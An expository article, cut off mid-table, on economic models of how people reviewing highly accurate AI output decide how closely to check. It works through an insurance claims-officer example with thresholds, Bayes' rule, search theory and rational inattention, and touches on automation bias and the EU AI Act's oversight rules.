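# Rational inattention and effort-choice models of reviewing highly accurate AI

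## What it means to review an AI's work

In human review of AI output, an AI system drafts a piece of work or recommends a decision, and a person accepts or overrides it before it takes effect. Radiologists work this way with AI readings of scans, programmers with code from AI agents, and insurance staff with AI recommendations on claims. The reviewer also decides how closely to check, usually without leaving a record of that decision. Economists model the reviewer as weighing the time and effort of checking against its benefit, which depends on how often the AI is wrong. When the AI is almost always right, the benefit is small, and approving without looking can be the reviewer's best choice. Effort-choice models describe whether the reviewer checks at all. Models of rational inattention, a theory in which people choose how much to learn because attention takes effort, also describe how thoroughly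 the reviewer checks.

Reviewing an AI's work is part of human oversight, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines as supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. Oversight can happen in real time or afterwards, for instance through logs and audits. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), researchers regard reviewing outputs as key to overseeing any AI system, but most of their work is either conceptual or based on artificial verification tasks. Much less is therefore known about how reviewers behave over months in a real job than about how they behave in experiments.

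A claims officer at an insurer might review the work of an AI system that reads each claim, compares it with the policy and recommends an amount to pay. She can approve the recommendation at once, or first open the policy, read the invoices and compare the dates. She wrongly defers if she approves a recommended payment that the policy does not cover, and wrongly overrides if she rejects a recommendation that was right.

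### Review that exists only on paper

Nominal oversight is review that formally takes place but would not catch the AI's errors. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, a step that requires a person to approve every output "supplies no oversight at all" if people approve as a matter of routine. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep humans in control while weakening the control they actually have.

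Sometimes the fault lies in the set-up of the job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with the review of AI-written software, mentions reviewers who see too little, arrive too late or have no authority to stop the work. An employer can find faults of this sort by reading its own procedures. Two other causes lie with the reviewer, and a perfectly good procedure can hide them both:

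- **Effort withdrawal:** the reviewer could find the error and chooses not to look for it.
- **Skill loss:** the reviewer looks hard and can no longer find errors that he or she once could.

The distinction matters because the remedies have little in common. Suppose the claims officer has stopped opening the policy because it is not worth her time. The insurer can make the policy quicker to consult, or make missed errors matter more to her. A refresher course on exclusions would not help, since she already knows them. Now suppose she reads the policy carefully but no longer recognises the exclusion that the AI overlooked. A bonus for every error caught would make her read for longer but catch few extra errors. She needs practice, probably on claims that she assesses without the AI.

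The insurer can't easily tell the two apart, because in both cases it sees an officer who approves nearly everything. It would see much the same if a diligent officer were working with an excellent AI. To distinguish them, the insurer has to run a test, such as raising the reward for finding errors and watching whether she finds more.

Much of the writing on oversight does not separate loss of attention from loss of ability. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". One reason they give is that users who must approve one prompt after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. Another is that overseers lose skill. Here they cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an irony of automation: the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's own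 skills decay, so that the operator is least prepared when the system fails. Their position paper gathers findings from many fields to support a programme of design changes. It does not try to measure how much of the damage comes from each source, which an employer with a limited budget for remedies needs to know.

### The choice in numbers

Six quantities describe the reviewer's situation. The last column gives invented values for the claims officer in units of money, with her time and effort also converted to money.

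| Symbol | Meaning | Claims officer |
|---|---|---|
| q | AI error rate: the share of AI outputs that are wrong before review | varies |
| h | Detection rate: the chance that a check finds an error that is there | 80% |
| f | False-alarm rate: the chance that a check wrongly condemns a correct output | zero unless stated |
| c | Checking cost: what a check costs the reviewer in time and effort | 5 |
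| B_d | Cost to the reviewer of wrongly deferring | 250 |
| B_o | Cost to the reviewer of wrongly overriding | varies |

An error that gets past the officer costs the insurer 10,000. Her own loss of 250 might represent a smaller bonus, a mark on her record and an unpleasant conversation.

To compare approving with checking, economists use the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If the AI is wrong in 10% of claims, approving without checking gives the officer an expected loss of 0.10 × 250 = 25 per claim. If she checks, she loses 5 for certain, and the errors she misses add an expected 0.10 × 0.20 × 250 = 5, for a total of 10, so she does better to check.

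Now let the error rate fall to 1%. Approving without a look costs her 2.5 per claim. Checking costs 5 plus 0.01 × 0.20 × 250 = 0.5, or 5.5 altogether. The officer is as skilled as before and the penalty for a missed error is the same, yet she now does better not to look. Somewhere between the two rates lies her checking threshold, the AI error rate below which a reviewer does better not to check. (In *Counting the Bandages* (2026) the corresponding figure is 4.5%, for a test in which an AI model and not a person did the reviewing.)

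At an error rate of 1%, the insurer loses an average of 100 per claim without checks and 20 with them. Each check is therefore worth 80 to the insurer, but the officer who performs it is 3 worse off than if she had skipped it.

### Learning from a check

A check produces evidence, and evidence can mislead. Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, given what a person believed before. For a reviewer whose check has raised an alarm, the rule is

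P(output is wrong, given an alarm) = qh / (qh + (1 − q)f).

Suppose the officer's checks have a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the AI errs in 1% of claims. Among 10,000 claims, 100 are wrong, and the checks raise an alarm on 80 of them. They also raise an alarm on 495 of the 9,900 correct claims. So 80 of 575 alarms are genuine, about 14%. After an alarm, the officer should still think the AI is much more likely to be right than wrong. If the AI erred in 10% of claims, 64% of alarms would be genuine.

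The AI's accuracy thus weakens the reviewer's evidence of errors as well as her motive to look for them. An officer who trusts every alarm will override good recommendations far more often than bad ones. Whether she should override when she thinks a recommendation has a 14% chance of being wrong depends on how B_o compares with B_d, that is, on how harshly her employer punishes one mistake relative to the other.

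Bayes' rule also applies before the check begins. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of teams that process AI drafts, starts from the observation that experienced reviewers spend more time on some drafts than on others. They skim each draft, notice warning signs in the task or the text, and revise their estimate of the probability that it contains an error before deciding how long to spend on it. The claims officer may quickly approve a claim for a cracked windscreen and spend longer on one for a house fire, even though the AI's average error rate across all claims is 1%.

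The general theory has the same order of events. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) sets out the standard model, in which a person chooses what to pay attention to, receives a signal, updates her belief by Bayes' rule and then acts. A more informative signal takes more effort to get, with informativeness measured using information theory. If getting information takes enough effort, or her prior belief is strong enough, she may consider only one action. For a reviewer of highly accurate AI, that action would be approval.

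### An employer who cannot see effort

Even if a check is worth 80 to the insurer and costs the officer 5, the insurer cannot simply pay her for making it, because it cannot see whether she did. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) depends on the effort of another (the agent) who has different interests and whose effort the principal cannot observe directly.

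The effort a person puts into reviewing AI output is hard to observe, because they press the same button whether they checked it carefully or not at all. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that in software, a proposed change that is easy to approve can look much like one that somebody has verified, and that the number of human approvals doesn't show how thorough the review was.

The insurer can learn little more from the officer's results than from the button about whether she read the claims. At an error rate of 1%, an officer who approves 500 claims in a month without reading any will be right on about 495 of them. Had she checked every one, she would on average have let through one error instead of five. Chance can hide a difference of that size in a single month, and the insurer may learn of a wrong payment a year later or never. Most employers cannot solve this by making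 the officer bear the full 10,000, since few employees could pay it or would accept a job on those terms. The gap between 250 and 10,000 therefore remains, and the insurer has to work with pay, audits and the design of the task. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports Bastani and Cachon's result that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

### Automation bias and complacency

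Psychologists and engineers knew about inattentive reviewers long before economists modelled them. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has two main terms for the problem. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a system that the operator believes is reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid's output. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows the aid's wrong advice.

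The standard review is Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency arises when operators have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both experts and novices, whether they work alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. They explain both complacency and automation bias through attention, which in their model depends on the person, the situation and the characteristics of the automation.

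This describes behaviour very like the claims officer's, but doesn't derive it from a choice. The economic account uses q, h, c and B_d to work out when a reviewer will stop checking, so it predicts what happens when an employer changes one of those quantities. In that account, an officer who approves claims unread at an error rate of 1% is doing what is best for herself, though the insurer loses, whereas the word "bias" suggests that she is making a mistake. The models don't require her to calculate this consciously. Maćkowiak and colleagues say that a manager setting prices acts "as if" she were choosing how her decisions respond to market conditions, and the claim about reviewers is equally modest.

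The 2010 findings are consistent with both accounts. An economist would also expect less checking under heavy load, because competing tasks make attention scarcer, and would expect instructions to be careful to fail, because they change none of the quantities in the table. Experiments that vary the effort of checking distinguish the accounts better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes studies in which participants engaged more with the AI's output when verifying it took less effort, or when the consequences of an error became more salient. A choice model predicts the response to effort. It explains the response to salience less well, because a reminder does not make an error any more serious, and a reviewer who had already weighed the consequences would have no reason to react. Both accounts are probably partly true of most reviewers.

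### Laws that rely on the reviewer

The question matters in practice because legislators have made human review a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while these are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They also find it odd that the provider, who builds the system, must enable awareness of the bias when the over-reliance occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and has to assign competent people to oversee it.

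These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness and the pricing of life and health insurance as examples from Annex III, and medical devices from Annex I. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for some Annex I products where other EU law protects people equally well. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

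Every item on Article 14's list concerns what an overseer is able to do, and the Article leaves the incentive to do it to the employer. A claims officer could fully meet the awareness requirement by knowing exactly how heavily she relies on the AI, but at an error rate of 1% she would still be better off by 3 on every claim she did not read.

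## When checking stops being worth its cost

The claims officer's checking threshold lies somewhere between AI error rates of 1% and 10%. The simplest way to find it is to assume that each check has a fixed cost and that she either does it in full or skips it.

### A check of fixed cost

Approving a claim unread costs the officer q·B_d on average, and checking it costs c + q(1 − h)B_d. Checking is worthwhile if it costs no more than approving unread, which simplifies to

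q·h·B_d ≥ c.

The left-hand side is the average loss a check prevents. Dividing both sides by h·B_d gives the checking threshold, c/(h·B_d). For the officer it is 5/(0.8 × 250) = 2.5%, or one wrong recommendation in 40.

Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the "testing" threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. A reviewer has an upper threshold too, since she would do better to reject everything unread if the AI were nearly always wrong. With a penalty of 250 for either kind of mistake, that threshold is an error rate of about 82%. Nobody would deploy such a system, so only the lower threshold matters here.

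The condition also sets a limit on how much a check can cost and still be worthwhile. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends making verification less costly than uncritical acceptance. At an error rate of 1%, a check prevents an average loss of 2. A new screen layout that cut the checking cost from 5 to 3 would therefore not lead her to check, but one that cut it below 2 would lead her to read every claim. If the error rate then fell to 0.1%, a check would have to cost less than 0.2, because the limit falls in proportion to the error rate.

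Some claims can be worth checking even when the average error rate is too low to justify checking them all. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 claims are routine, with an error rate of 0.4%, and 1,000 are complicated, with an error rate of 6.4%. The average is 1%, well below the officer's threshold. If she can tell the two kinds apart at a glance, she will still check the complicated claims. They contain 64 of the 100 errors, and she will find about 51 of those 64 by reading a tenth of the claims.

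The example so far has assumed that correcting an error takes no effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) instead assumes that a worker who finds an error must redo the task, which takes effort and can produce a new mistake. Suppose that redoing a claim costs the officer 40 and that she gets it right nine times in ten. Finding an error then saves her 0.9 × 250 − 40 = 185 instead of 250, so she has less reason to check, and her threshold rises to 3.4%.

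A detection rate of 80% may also be too high. Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the rate from data on clinicians who diagnosed patients with and without AI. Their example covers one clinician and 38 cases, and it counts a case as a success only if the diagnosis matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone succeeded in 36.8%. Under their model, these rates imply that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. At that detection rate, the claims officer's threshold would be above 21%. The estimate is only an illustration, and it reflects both how hard the clinician chose to look and how much they could find.

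### The gap between the officer and the insurer

The insurer has much more at stake than the officer. If it counts her cost of 5 as its own, its threshold is 5/(0.8 × 10,000) = 0.0625%, or one wrong recommendation in 1,600. At any error rate between 0.0625% and 2.5%, the insurer would want her to check every claim, but her own best choice is to rubber-stamp them all.

The region is wide enough to include both an AI that errs in 0.1% of claims and one that errs in 1%. Counting the officer's effort, the average loss from each skipped check rises with the error rate, from 3 at 0.1% to 75 at 1% and almost 195 just below 2.5%. Above 2.5%, she starts to read again.

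The officer's threshold is 40 times the insurer's, whatever the values of c and h, because the insurer's loss from a missed error is 40 times hers. A faster check or a more skilled officer lowers both thresholds in proportion. This can move a particular AI system out of the region, but only a change in the stakes closes the region itself.

Huang and colleagues build the same conflict into their model by assuming that the institution gains more than the worker from a correct result. They also let the institution bear only part of the worker's private cost, 30% in their numerical example. This seems realistic for a salaried officer, whose boredom costs the insurer little. If the insurer bore 30% of her private cost of 5, its threshold would fall to about 0.02% and the region would widen. Huang and colleagues call the resulting behaviour rational over-delegation, because the worker knows how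 accurate the AI is and has no psychological bias.

In theory, a large enough fine would make the officer check as carefully as the insurer wants. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) contains a theorem stating that an employee and an organisation prefer the same verification effort if the expected fine for a defect equals the damage it does. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the probability that an audit leads to it. If the insurer traced one wrong payment in 20 back to the officer, it would have to fine her 200,000 for each one it traced. The theorem assumes that the organisation can collect the fine and that the employee is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average loss. Neither assumption is realistic for the officer, who might fear such a fine enough to reject every claim that looked at all unusual.

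### When most alarms are false

Suppose now that the officer's checks wrongly condemn 2% of correct recommendations, and that she rejects every claim that raises an alarm. Each check then carries a risk of wrongly overriding, and the condition becomes

q·h·B_d − (1 − q)·f·B_o ≥ c.

Solving for q gives a threshold of (c + f·B_o)/(h·B_d + f·B_o). If the officer also loses 250 when she wrongly overrides a claim, this is 10/205, or about 4.9%. A false-alarm rate of only 2% almost doubles her threshold because nearly every claim she checks is correct. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the same formula for medical tests, with the cost and harm of the test in place of c.

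Even a free check can be worthless if the AI rarely errs. When c is zero and the penalties are equal, the threshold is f/(h + f), or 0.02/0.82, which is about 2.4%. Below that error rate, most alarms are false. If the AI errs in 1% of 10,000 claims, the officer's checks raise 80 genuine alarms and 198 false ones. Rejecting all 278 claims would avoid losses of 20,000 but incur losses of 49,500. If she ignored the alarms instead, the checks would have no effect.

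An alarm multiplies the odds that a recommendation is wrong by h/f, which is called the positive likelihood ratio in medicine and is 40 for the officer. With equal penalties, she should override only when a recommendation is more likely wrong than right, so the odds of an error before the check must be at least 1 to 40. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how to derive a testing threshold for tuberculosis from the likelihood ratio in this way. If an AI errs once in 1,000 claims, the officer would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.08% for even an effortless check to be useful. She would have to be about as reliable on correct cases as the AI itself. Unequal penalties change the minimum odds, and a reviewer who is penalized more for wrongly deferring than for wrongly overriding can tolerate more false alarms.

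Medical screening routinely produces more false alarms than true ones. *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a draft textbook chapter, gives the example of 10,000 women in their forties who have a first mammogram. Of the 28 who have invasive breast cancer, 21 test positive, but so do 698 women without it, so fewer than 3% of positive results are correct. Screening can still make sense, because missing a cancer is much worse than raising a false alarm, and because about 93% of positive results only call for further evaluation.

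The officer could likewise take a second look before she rejects a claim. Suppose this look costs another 5 and has the same detection and false-alarm rates, and she rejects only after two alarms. At an error rate of 1%, the second look confirms about 64 of the 80 genuine alarms but only 4 of the 198 false ones. She now misses more errors, yet her threshold falls from 4.9% to 3.3%. This calculation assumes the two looks are independent. If she misread an exclusion in the policy, she may well misread it again, so a colleague's second look would probably be worth more than her own.

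The table compares the officer's thresholds with the insurer's, on the assumption that a wrongly rejected claim costs the insurer 250 as well.

| Kind of check | Officer's threshold | Insurer's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 5, no false alarms | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| Costs 5, 2% false alarms | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| Free, 2% false alarms | 2.4% | 0.06% |
| Costs 5, 2% false alarms, second look after an alarm | 3.3% | 0.08% |

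### Deciding how long to look

A check usually involves several steps. The officer can glance at the invoice total, compare the dates or read the whole policy, and she can stop at any point. The mathematics of when to stop looking comes from search theory, which Bernard Koopman and colleagues in a US Navy antisubmarine group began to develop during the Second World War (Richardson, *Search Theory*, 1986). Searchers later used it to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and the submarine Scorpion, lost in 1968.

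Koopman (1957) showed how best to distribute searching effort, in a paper that closely resembles a chapter of an earlier confidential report. He used an exponential detection function, in which the chance of having found the target after a time z is 1 − e^(−Kz). A target still hidden after an hour is therefore as likely to turn up in the next hour as it was in the first. Since it may already have turned up, each extra hour adds less to the overall chance of success. To plan a search with limited time, the searcher sets a minimum gain per unit of effort and stops looking in each place once further search would gain less than that. Places too unlikely to meet the minimum get no effort. In Richardson's example, where the target's position follows a bell curve around a best guess, the search stays inside a circle around that guess, and the circle widens as more time becomes available.

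Solomon Shalom Lijo, an independent researcher who works on AI software, applies this theory to the review of AI drafts in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint from October 2026. Proposition 1 gives an upper limit on how much AI can speed up a task. If the task takes H minutes without AI, and with AI a person spends P minutes specifying it, L minutes waiting and V minutes checking the draft, the speedup is at most a factor of H/(P + L + V), however accurate the AI is.

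Lijo illustrates the limit with GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Experts take an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess an AI's version of it. Even if the AI delivered perfect work instantly, an expert who reviewed everything would be at most 3.7 times as fast as one working without AI. When OpenAI announced the test, it said that AI could complete the tasks about 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out review time. The limit helps explain why employers and reviewers are tempted to cut checking, since review takes up almost all the remaining time once AI can produce drafts in seconds.

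Proposition 2 describes how long a sensible reviewer checks. Let κ be the average time needed to find an error that is there, and R the time needed to repair it, with B_d also measured in minutes. After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer has not found is q·e^(−V/κ). One more minute finds such an error with a probability of about 1/κ and saves B_d − R. The extra minute is therefore worth spending as long as

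q·e^(−V/κ) × (B_d − R)/κ > 1.

The reviewer checks until the chance of a remaining error falls to q† = κ/(B_d − R). If it is already that low at the start, she does not check. Otherwise, she checks for κ·ln(q/q†) minutes, and the escape rate is q† regardless of the AI's original error rate.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an error that escapes counts as a loss of 600 minutes. This puts q† at 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts, the reviewer checks each one for about 12 minutes and finds 92% of the errors. At an error rate of 2%, she checks for just over 4 minutes and finds 58%. At 1%, she spends 50 seconds on each draft and finds only 15%. In all three cases, 0.85% of drafts are still wrong when she has finished, so improving the AI saves her time without making the finished work more accurate. Accuracy improves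 only once the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, where she stops checking.

Over this range, the employer can get more accurate work by making errors easier to find. If the average time to find an error fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, the escape rate would halve to about 0.42%. The reviewer would not always finish sooner, because when the AI's error rate is just above the threshold, easier checking gives her a reason to check for longer. According to Lijo, easier checking shortens her working time only at error rates above about 2.8 times q†, or 2.4% in this example.

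The mathematics is not new, as Lijo acknowledges. It is Koopman's solution for a search with only one place to look. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive the same logarithmic rule from a model of overloaded teams. Lijo's paper is a preprint, but that matters little for the formula because the proof is only a few lines long and easy to check. The paper has no new data on whether people behave this way.

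### Assumptions behind the formulas

The constant escape rate depends on several assumptions, some of which are doubtful for real reviewers.

- **One error per draft.** A draft contains at most one error that matters, and a repaired draft is sound. Real drafts can contain several errors, and a repair can leave something wrong.
- **Steady search.** An error that the reviewer has not yet found is equally likely to turn up in each further minute. Some errors are obvious at once and others require her to understand the whole case first. Lijo tried detection curves of both shapes. Checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate drifted as the AI improved.
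- **A fixed checking time.** The reviewer decides in advance how long to check and does not stop when she finds an error. If she does stop, more accurate AI leads to slightly more escaped errors. In the example, the escape rate is 0.60% when the AI errs in 30% of drafts, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%.
- **Correct beliefs.** The reviewer knows the AI's error rate. If she thinks it is lower than it is, she checks too little.
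- **No false alarms.** Lijo argues that a false alarm adds repair time but no escaped errors. That is reasonable for a report whose author looks up a suspicious figure and finds it was right. It is not true of a claims officer who rejects a valid claim.

The reviewer in the model also weighs the full cost of an escaped error, even if somebody else pays it. This assumption is the furthest from the claims officer's position, but giving her and the insurer different values of B_d easily corrects it.

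### All-or-nothing and graded checking

To compare the search model with the fixed check, suppose the officer can spend any amount on a claim and spending 5 still finds 80% of errors. This makes κ about 3.1, measured in money. Ignoring repair costs, her threshold is 3.1/250, or about 1.24%, half the threshold for the fixed check. Each additional unit of effort finds fewer errors than the last, so a brief look can be worthwhile when a full check is not.

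| AI error rate | Spent on fixed check | Errors found by fixed check | Spent on graded check | Errors found by graded check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 80% | 6.5 | 88% |
| 5% | 5 | 80% | 4.3 | 75% |
| 3% | 5 | 80% | 2.7 | 59% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 1.5 | 38% |
| 1% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

If checking is all-or-nothing, the officer either checks as well as she ever did or doesn't check at all, and escaped errors jump at the threshold where she stops. If checking is graded, her review gradually becomes nominal. At an error rate of 2%, she still looks at every claim, and a manager would see her doing it, but she misses most of the errors.

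The insurer's threshold is about 0.03%, again 40 times lower than hers. With graded checking, they also disagree at error rates where she does check. When the AI errs in 5% of claims, she spends 4.3 on each and the insurer would want almost 16, a gap it would miss if it only asked whether she was checking.

Most jobs probably combine the two kinds of checking. Before the officer can search a claim for errors, she has to open the policy and remind herself how the product works. Suppose this costs her 2. A very brief look is then no longer worthwhile, and her threshold rises from 1.24% to about 3.2%. At that threshold, she goes straight from not searching to finding about 62% of the errors. A small set-up cost is enough to restore the sudden change in behaviour, which suggests that employers should pay attention to how long a check takes to start as well as to finish.

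Huang and colleagues find a different source of sudden changes in a model where the worker can also do the whole task without AI. When the worker delegates, verification effort rises smoothly from zero as the worker gets better at finding errors. The switch from doing the task by hand to delegating it is sudden, because partial delegation is never better than both extremes in their basic model. A small change in the AI or in the worker's ability can therefore move a person from doing every task by hand to delegating them all without checking any. The switch becomes gradual when they add a cost that rises with the degree of delegation.

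An employer could look for signs of graded or all-or-nothing checking in records of how long reviewers spend on each item. If checking is graded, review time should fall by roughly the same amount each time the AI's error rate halves, until it reaches zero. With all-or-nothing checking, it should stay constant as the error rate falls and then drop suddenly. Lijo's only test used an AI reviewer that was given the cost of each step. In 96% of its reviews it looked up either everything or nothing, even though partial checks would have caught some errors.

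## Rational inattention and the choice of how closely to look

So far the officer has decided only how much effort to put into a claim. Rational inattention covers both that decision and the choice of what to look for. She can compare the dates and ignore the invoices, or go straight to the exclusions, and she may learn a lot or very little in ten minutes depending on which she picks.

*Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity. Sims wanted to explain why prices and other economic decisions respond slowly to news. He took his measure of capacity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which engineers use to calculate how much information a line can carry. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) explains that, under this hypothesis, a person gets the signal most valuable for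 her decision among those that carry no more than a given amount of information. The limit is her own attention, which fits the claims officer, who can open the whole file with a click.

Sims treated people's capacity to process information as a fixed limit. In the version that Maćkowiak and colleagues use as a benchmark, people can take in as much information as they like, but each unit reduces their payoff by λ, the attention cost. If capacity is fixed, an employer who raises the penalty for missed errors can only draw the officer's attention away from something else, whereas in the benchmark version the higher penalty can increase her total attention.

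### Units of uncertainty

Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy. For an AI recommendation that is wrong with probability q, the entropy is

H(q) = −q·ln q − (1 − q)·ln(1 − q).

Entropy, measured in nats, is zero when the officer is certain whether the AI is right and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when right and wrong are equally likely. It is 0.325 at an AI error rate of 10% and 0.056 at 1%, so an accurate AI leaves little uncertainty for a check to remove.

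Mutual information is the amount by which a check reduces entropy on average. The officer's usual check finds 80% of errors and raises no false alarms. If the error rate is 10%, she finds an error in 8% of claims, which leaves no uncertainty about them. In the other 92% she finds nothing, and the chance that the recommendation is wrong falls to 2.2%, which has an entropy of 0.105. The average entropy after the check is 0.92 × 0.105, or 0.096. The check therefore reduces entropy from 0.325 to 0.096 on average, a difference of 0.229, so its cost in the theory is 0.229λ.

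One reason for using mutual information is that, when a message is coded as efficiently as possible, the average number of symbols the recipient needs is proportional to it. If the recipient puts the same effort into each symbol, their average effort is also proportional to mutual information, as the theory assumes.

### Habit and evidence

Suppose that wrongly deferring and wrongly overriding both cost the officer B. (Unequal penalties come in the next section.) Let p be the share of all recommendations that she rejects. In 2015 Matějka and McKay showed that a rationally inattentive person's choices follow a logit formula, which for the officer becomes

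P(reject, if the AI is wrong) = p·e^(B/λ) / (p·e^(B/λ) + 1 − p)

P(reject, if the AI is right) = p / (p + (1 − p)·e^(B/λ)).

The formula starts with the officer's overall tendency to reject, which gives odds of p to 1 − p. What she learns multiplies those odds by e^(B/λ) if the recommendation is wrong and divides them by the same factor if it is right. When the stakes are high or attention takes little effort, the factor is large and she rarely makes mistakes. As attention takes more effort, the factor approaches 1 and she treats right and wrong recommendations increasingly alike.

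The reviewer's decisions look partly random to an observer, since she might approve a claim on Monday and reject an identical one on Tuesday. Her habitual readiness to approve is also part of her best choice, and it changes with circumstances. If the AI improves, she becomes more likely to approve any given claim, including a wrong one.

Suppose λ is 62.5. With the usual penalty of 250, B/λ is 4 and the factor is about 55. If the AI errs in 10% of claims, her best rejection rate is 8.5%. She then rejects 84% of the wrong recommendations and 0.17% of the right ones.

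### When she does not look

Applying Bayes' rule to the logit formula gives the officer's beliefs when she decides. The share of recommendations that are wrong is 1/(1 + e^(B/λ)) among those she approves and e^(B/λ)/(1 + e^(B/λ)) among those she rejects. With B/λ at 4, these shares are 1.8% and 98.2%. Neither share depends on q, so however often the AI errs, she looks until she is 98.2% sure the recommendation is right or 98.2% sure it is wrong.

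Evidence can change her belief about a single claim, but it cannot change her average belief across all claims, which has to stay at q. The AI error rate must therefore be an average of the two figures:

q = p × 98.2% + (1 − p) × 1.8%.

At an error rate of 10%, this gives the rejection rate of 8.5%. At an error rate of 1%, no rejection rate works, because an average of 1.8% and 98.2% cannot be lower than both. The officer is already more certain than she would pay to become, so she approves everything unread. In general, she looks only if

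q > 1/(1 + e^(B/λ)).

The threshold is 11.9% when B/λ is 2, 1.8% when it is 4 and 0.67% when it is 5. With a penalty of 250, these ratios correspond to attention costs of 125, 62.5 and 50. The condition also gives the highest attention cost at which she still looks, B/ln((1 − q)/q). For the officer, this is 54 when the AI errs in 1% of claims.

The table shows what she does at an attention cost of 62.5.

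| AI error rate | Spent on attention | AI errors she rejects | Wrongly deferred | Wrongly overridden | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7 | 84% | 1.65% | 0.15% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 6.8 | 65% | 1.74% | 0.06% | 1.8% |
| 3% | 2.8 | 41% | 1.78% | 0.02% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 10% | 1.79% | under 0.01% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 0 | 0% | 1.00% | 0% | 1.0% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the officer devotes less and less attention to review, and the share of her final decisions that are wrong stays the same. A growing share of those wrong decisions are AI errors she let through. The search model produced the same plateau, but only by assuming there were no false alarms, whereas this model allows them.

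Once the AI's error rate is below 1.8%, she stops looking, and the final error rate falls as the AI's does. So with equal stakes and this kind of attention cost, the final decisions are never worse after she stops than while she was looking. The insurer, which has more at stake, would still want her to be more than 98.2% sure.

Beliefs do not stay constant in every decision problem. Maćkowiak and colleagues say that they often stay the same after small changes in what a person expected beforehand, provided there are no more possible states of the world than available actions. The officer's problem meets this condition because it has two states and two actions. The result might fail if she had to distinguish ten kinds of error with different consequences but could only approve or reject.

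### Adding a machine to a human decision

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, used the theory to study how a machine's input changes a person's accuracy, mistakes and effort. Their decision-maker judges whether a case is good or bad and gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. She can study all the evidence, but this takes attention. The machine processes part of the evidence perfectly and gives her the result without any attention on her part. A negative result proves that the case is bad. A positive result makes it more likely that the case is good, but she may still need to look at the rest of the evidence.

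For the claims officer, this could be a machine that checks whether the policy was in force on the day of the accident. If the policy had lapsed, she refuses the claim without further thought. If it was in force, an exclusion may still apply, and the machine doesn't check for exclusions.

Boyacı and colleagues prove that the machine never lowers the person's overall accuracy. Without it, she would start every case with the same belief. The machine raises that belief in some cases and lowers it in others, leaving the average unchanged. In their model, her accuracy is the same for every starting belief at which she chooses to look, and outside that range it rises towards 100% as her belief nears certainty in either direction. Spreading out her starting beliefs therefore can't lower her average accuracy.

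The machine always reduces the number of good cases she turns down, but it can increase the number of bad cases she accepts. The increase happens when she did not already strongly expect the case to be good.

Free information from the machine often saves the decision-maker effort, but a positive result can also create work by turning a case she would have dismissed into a close call, where attention is more useful. *Human and Machine* finds that the machine makes people work harder when they are most cognitively constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

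The following example combines these effects. Suppose that 30% of claims are payable and that the machine finds a valid policy in half of all claims, which raises the chance that such a claim is payable to 60%. The officer loses 250 for each mistake. Her attention cost is 125 when she has ample time and 250 when she is in a hurry.

| | Ample time, no machine | Ample time, machine | Time pressure, no machine | Time pressure, machine |
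|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent on attention | 30.7 | 19.2 | 7.2 | 11.4 |
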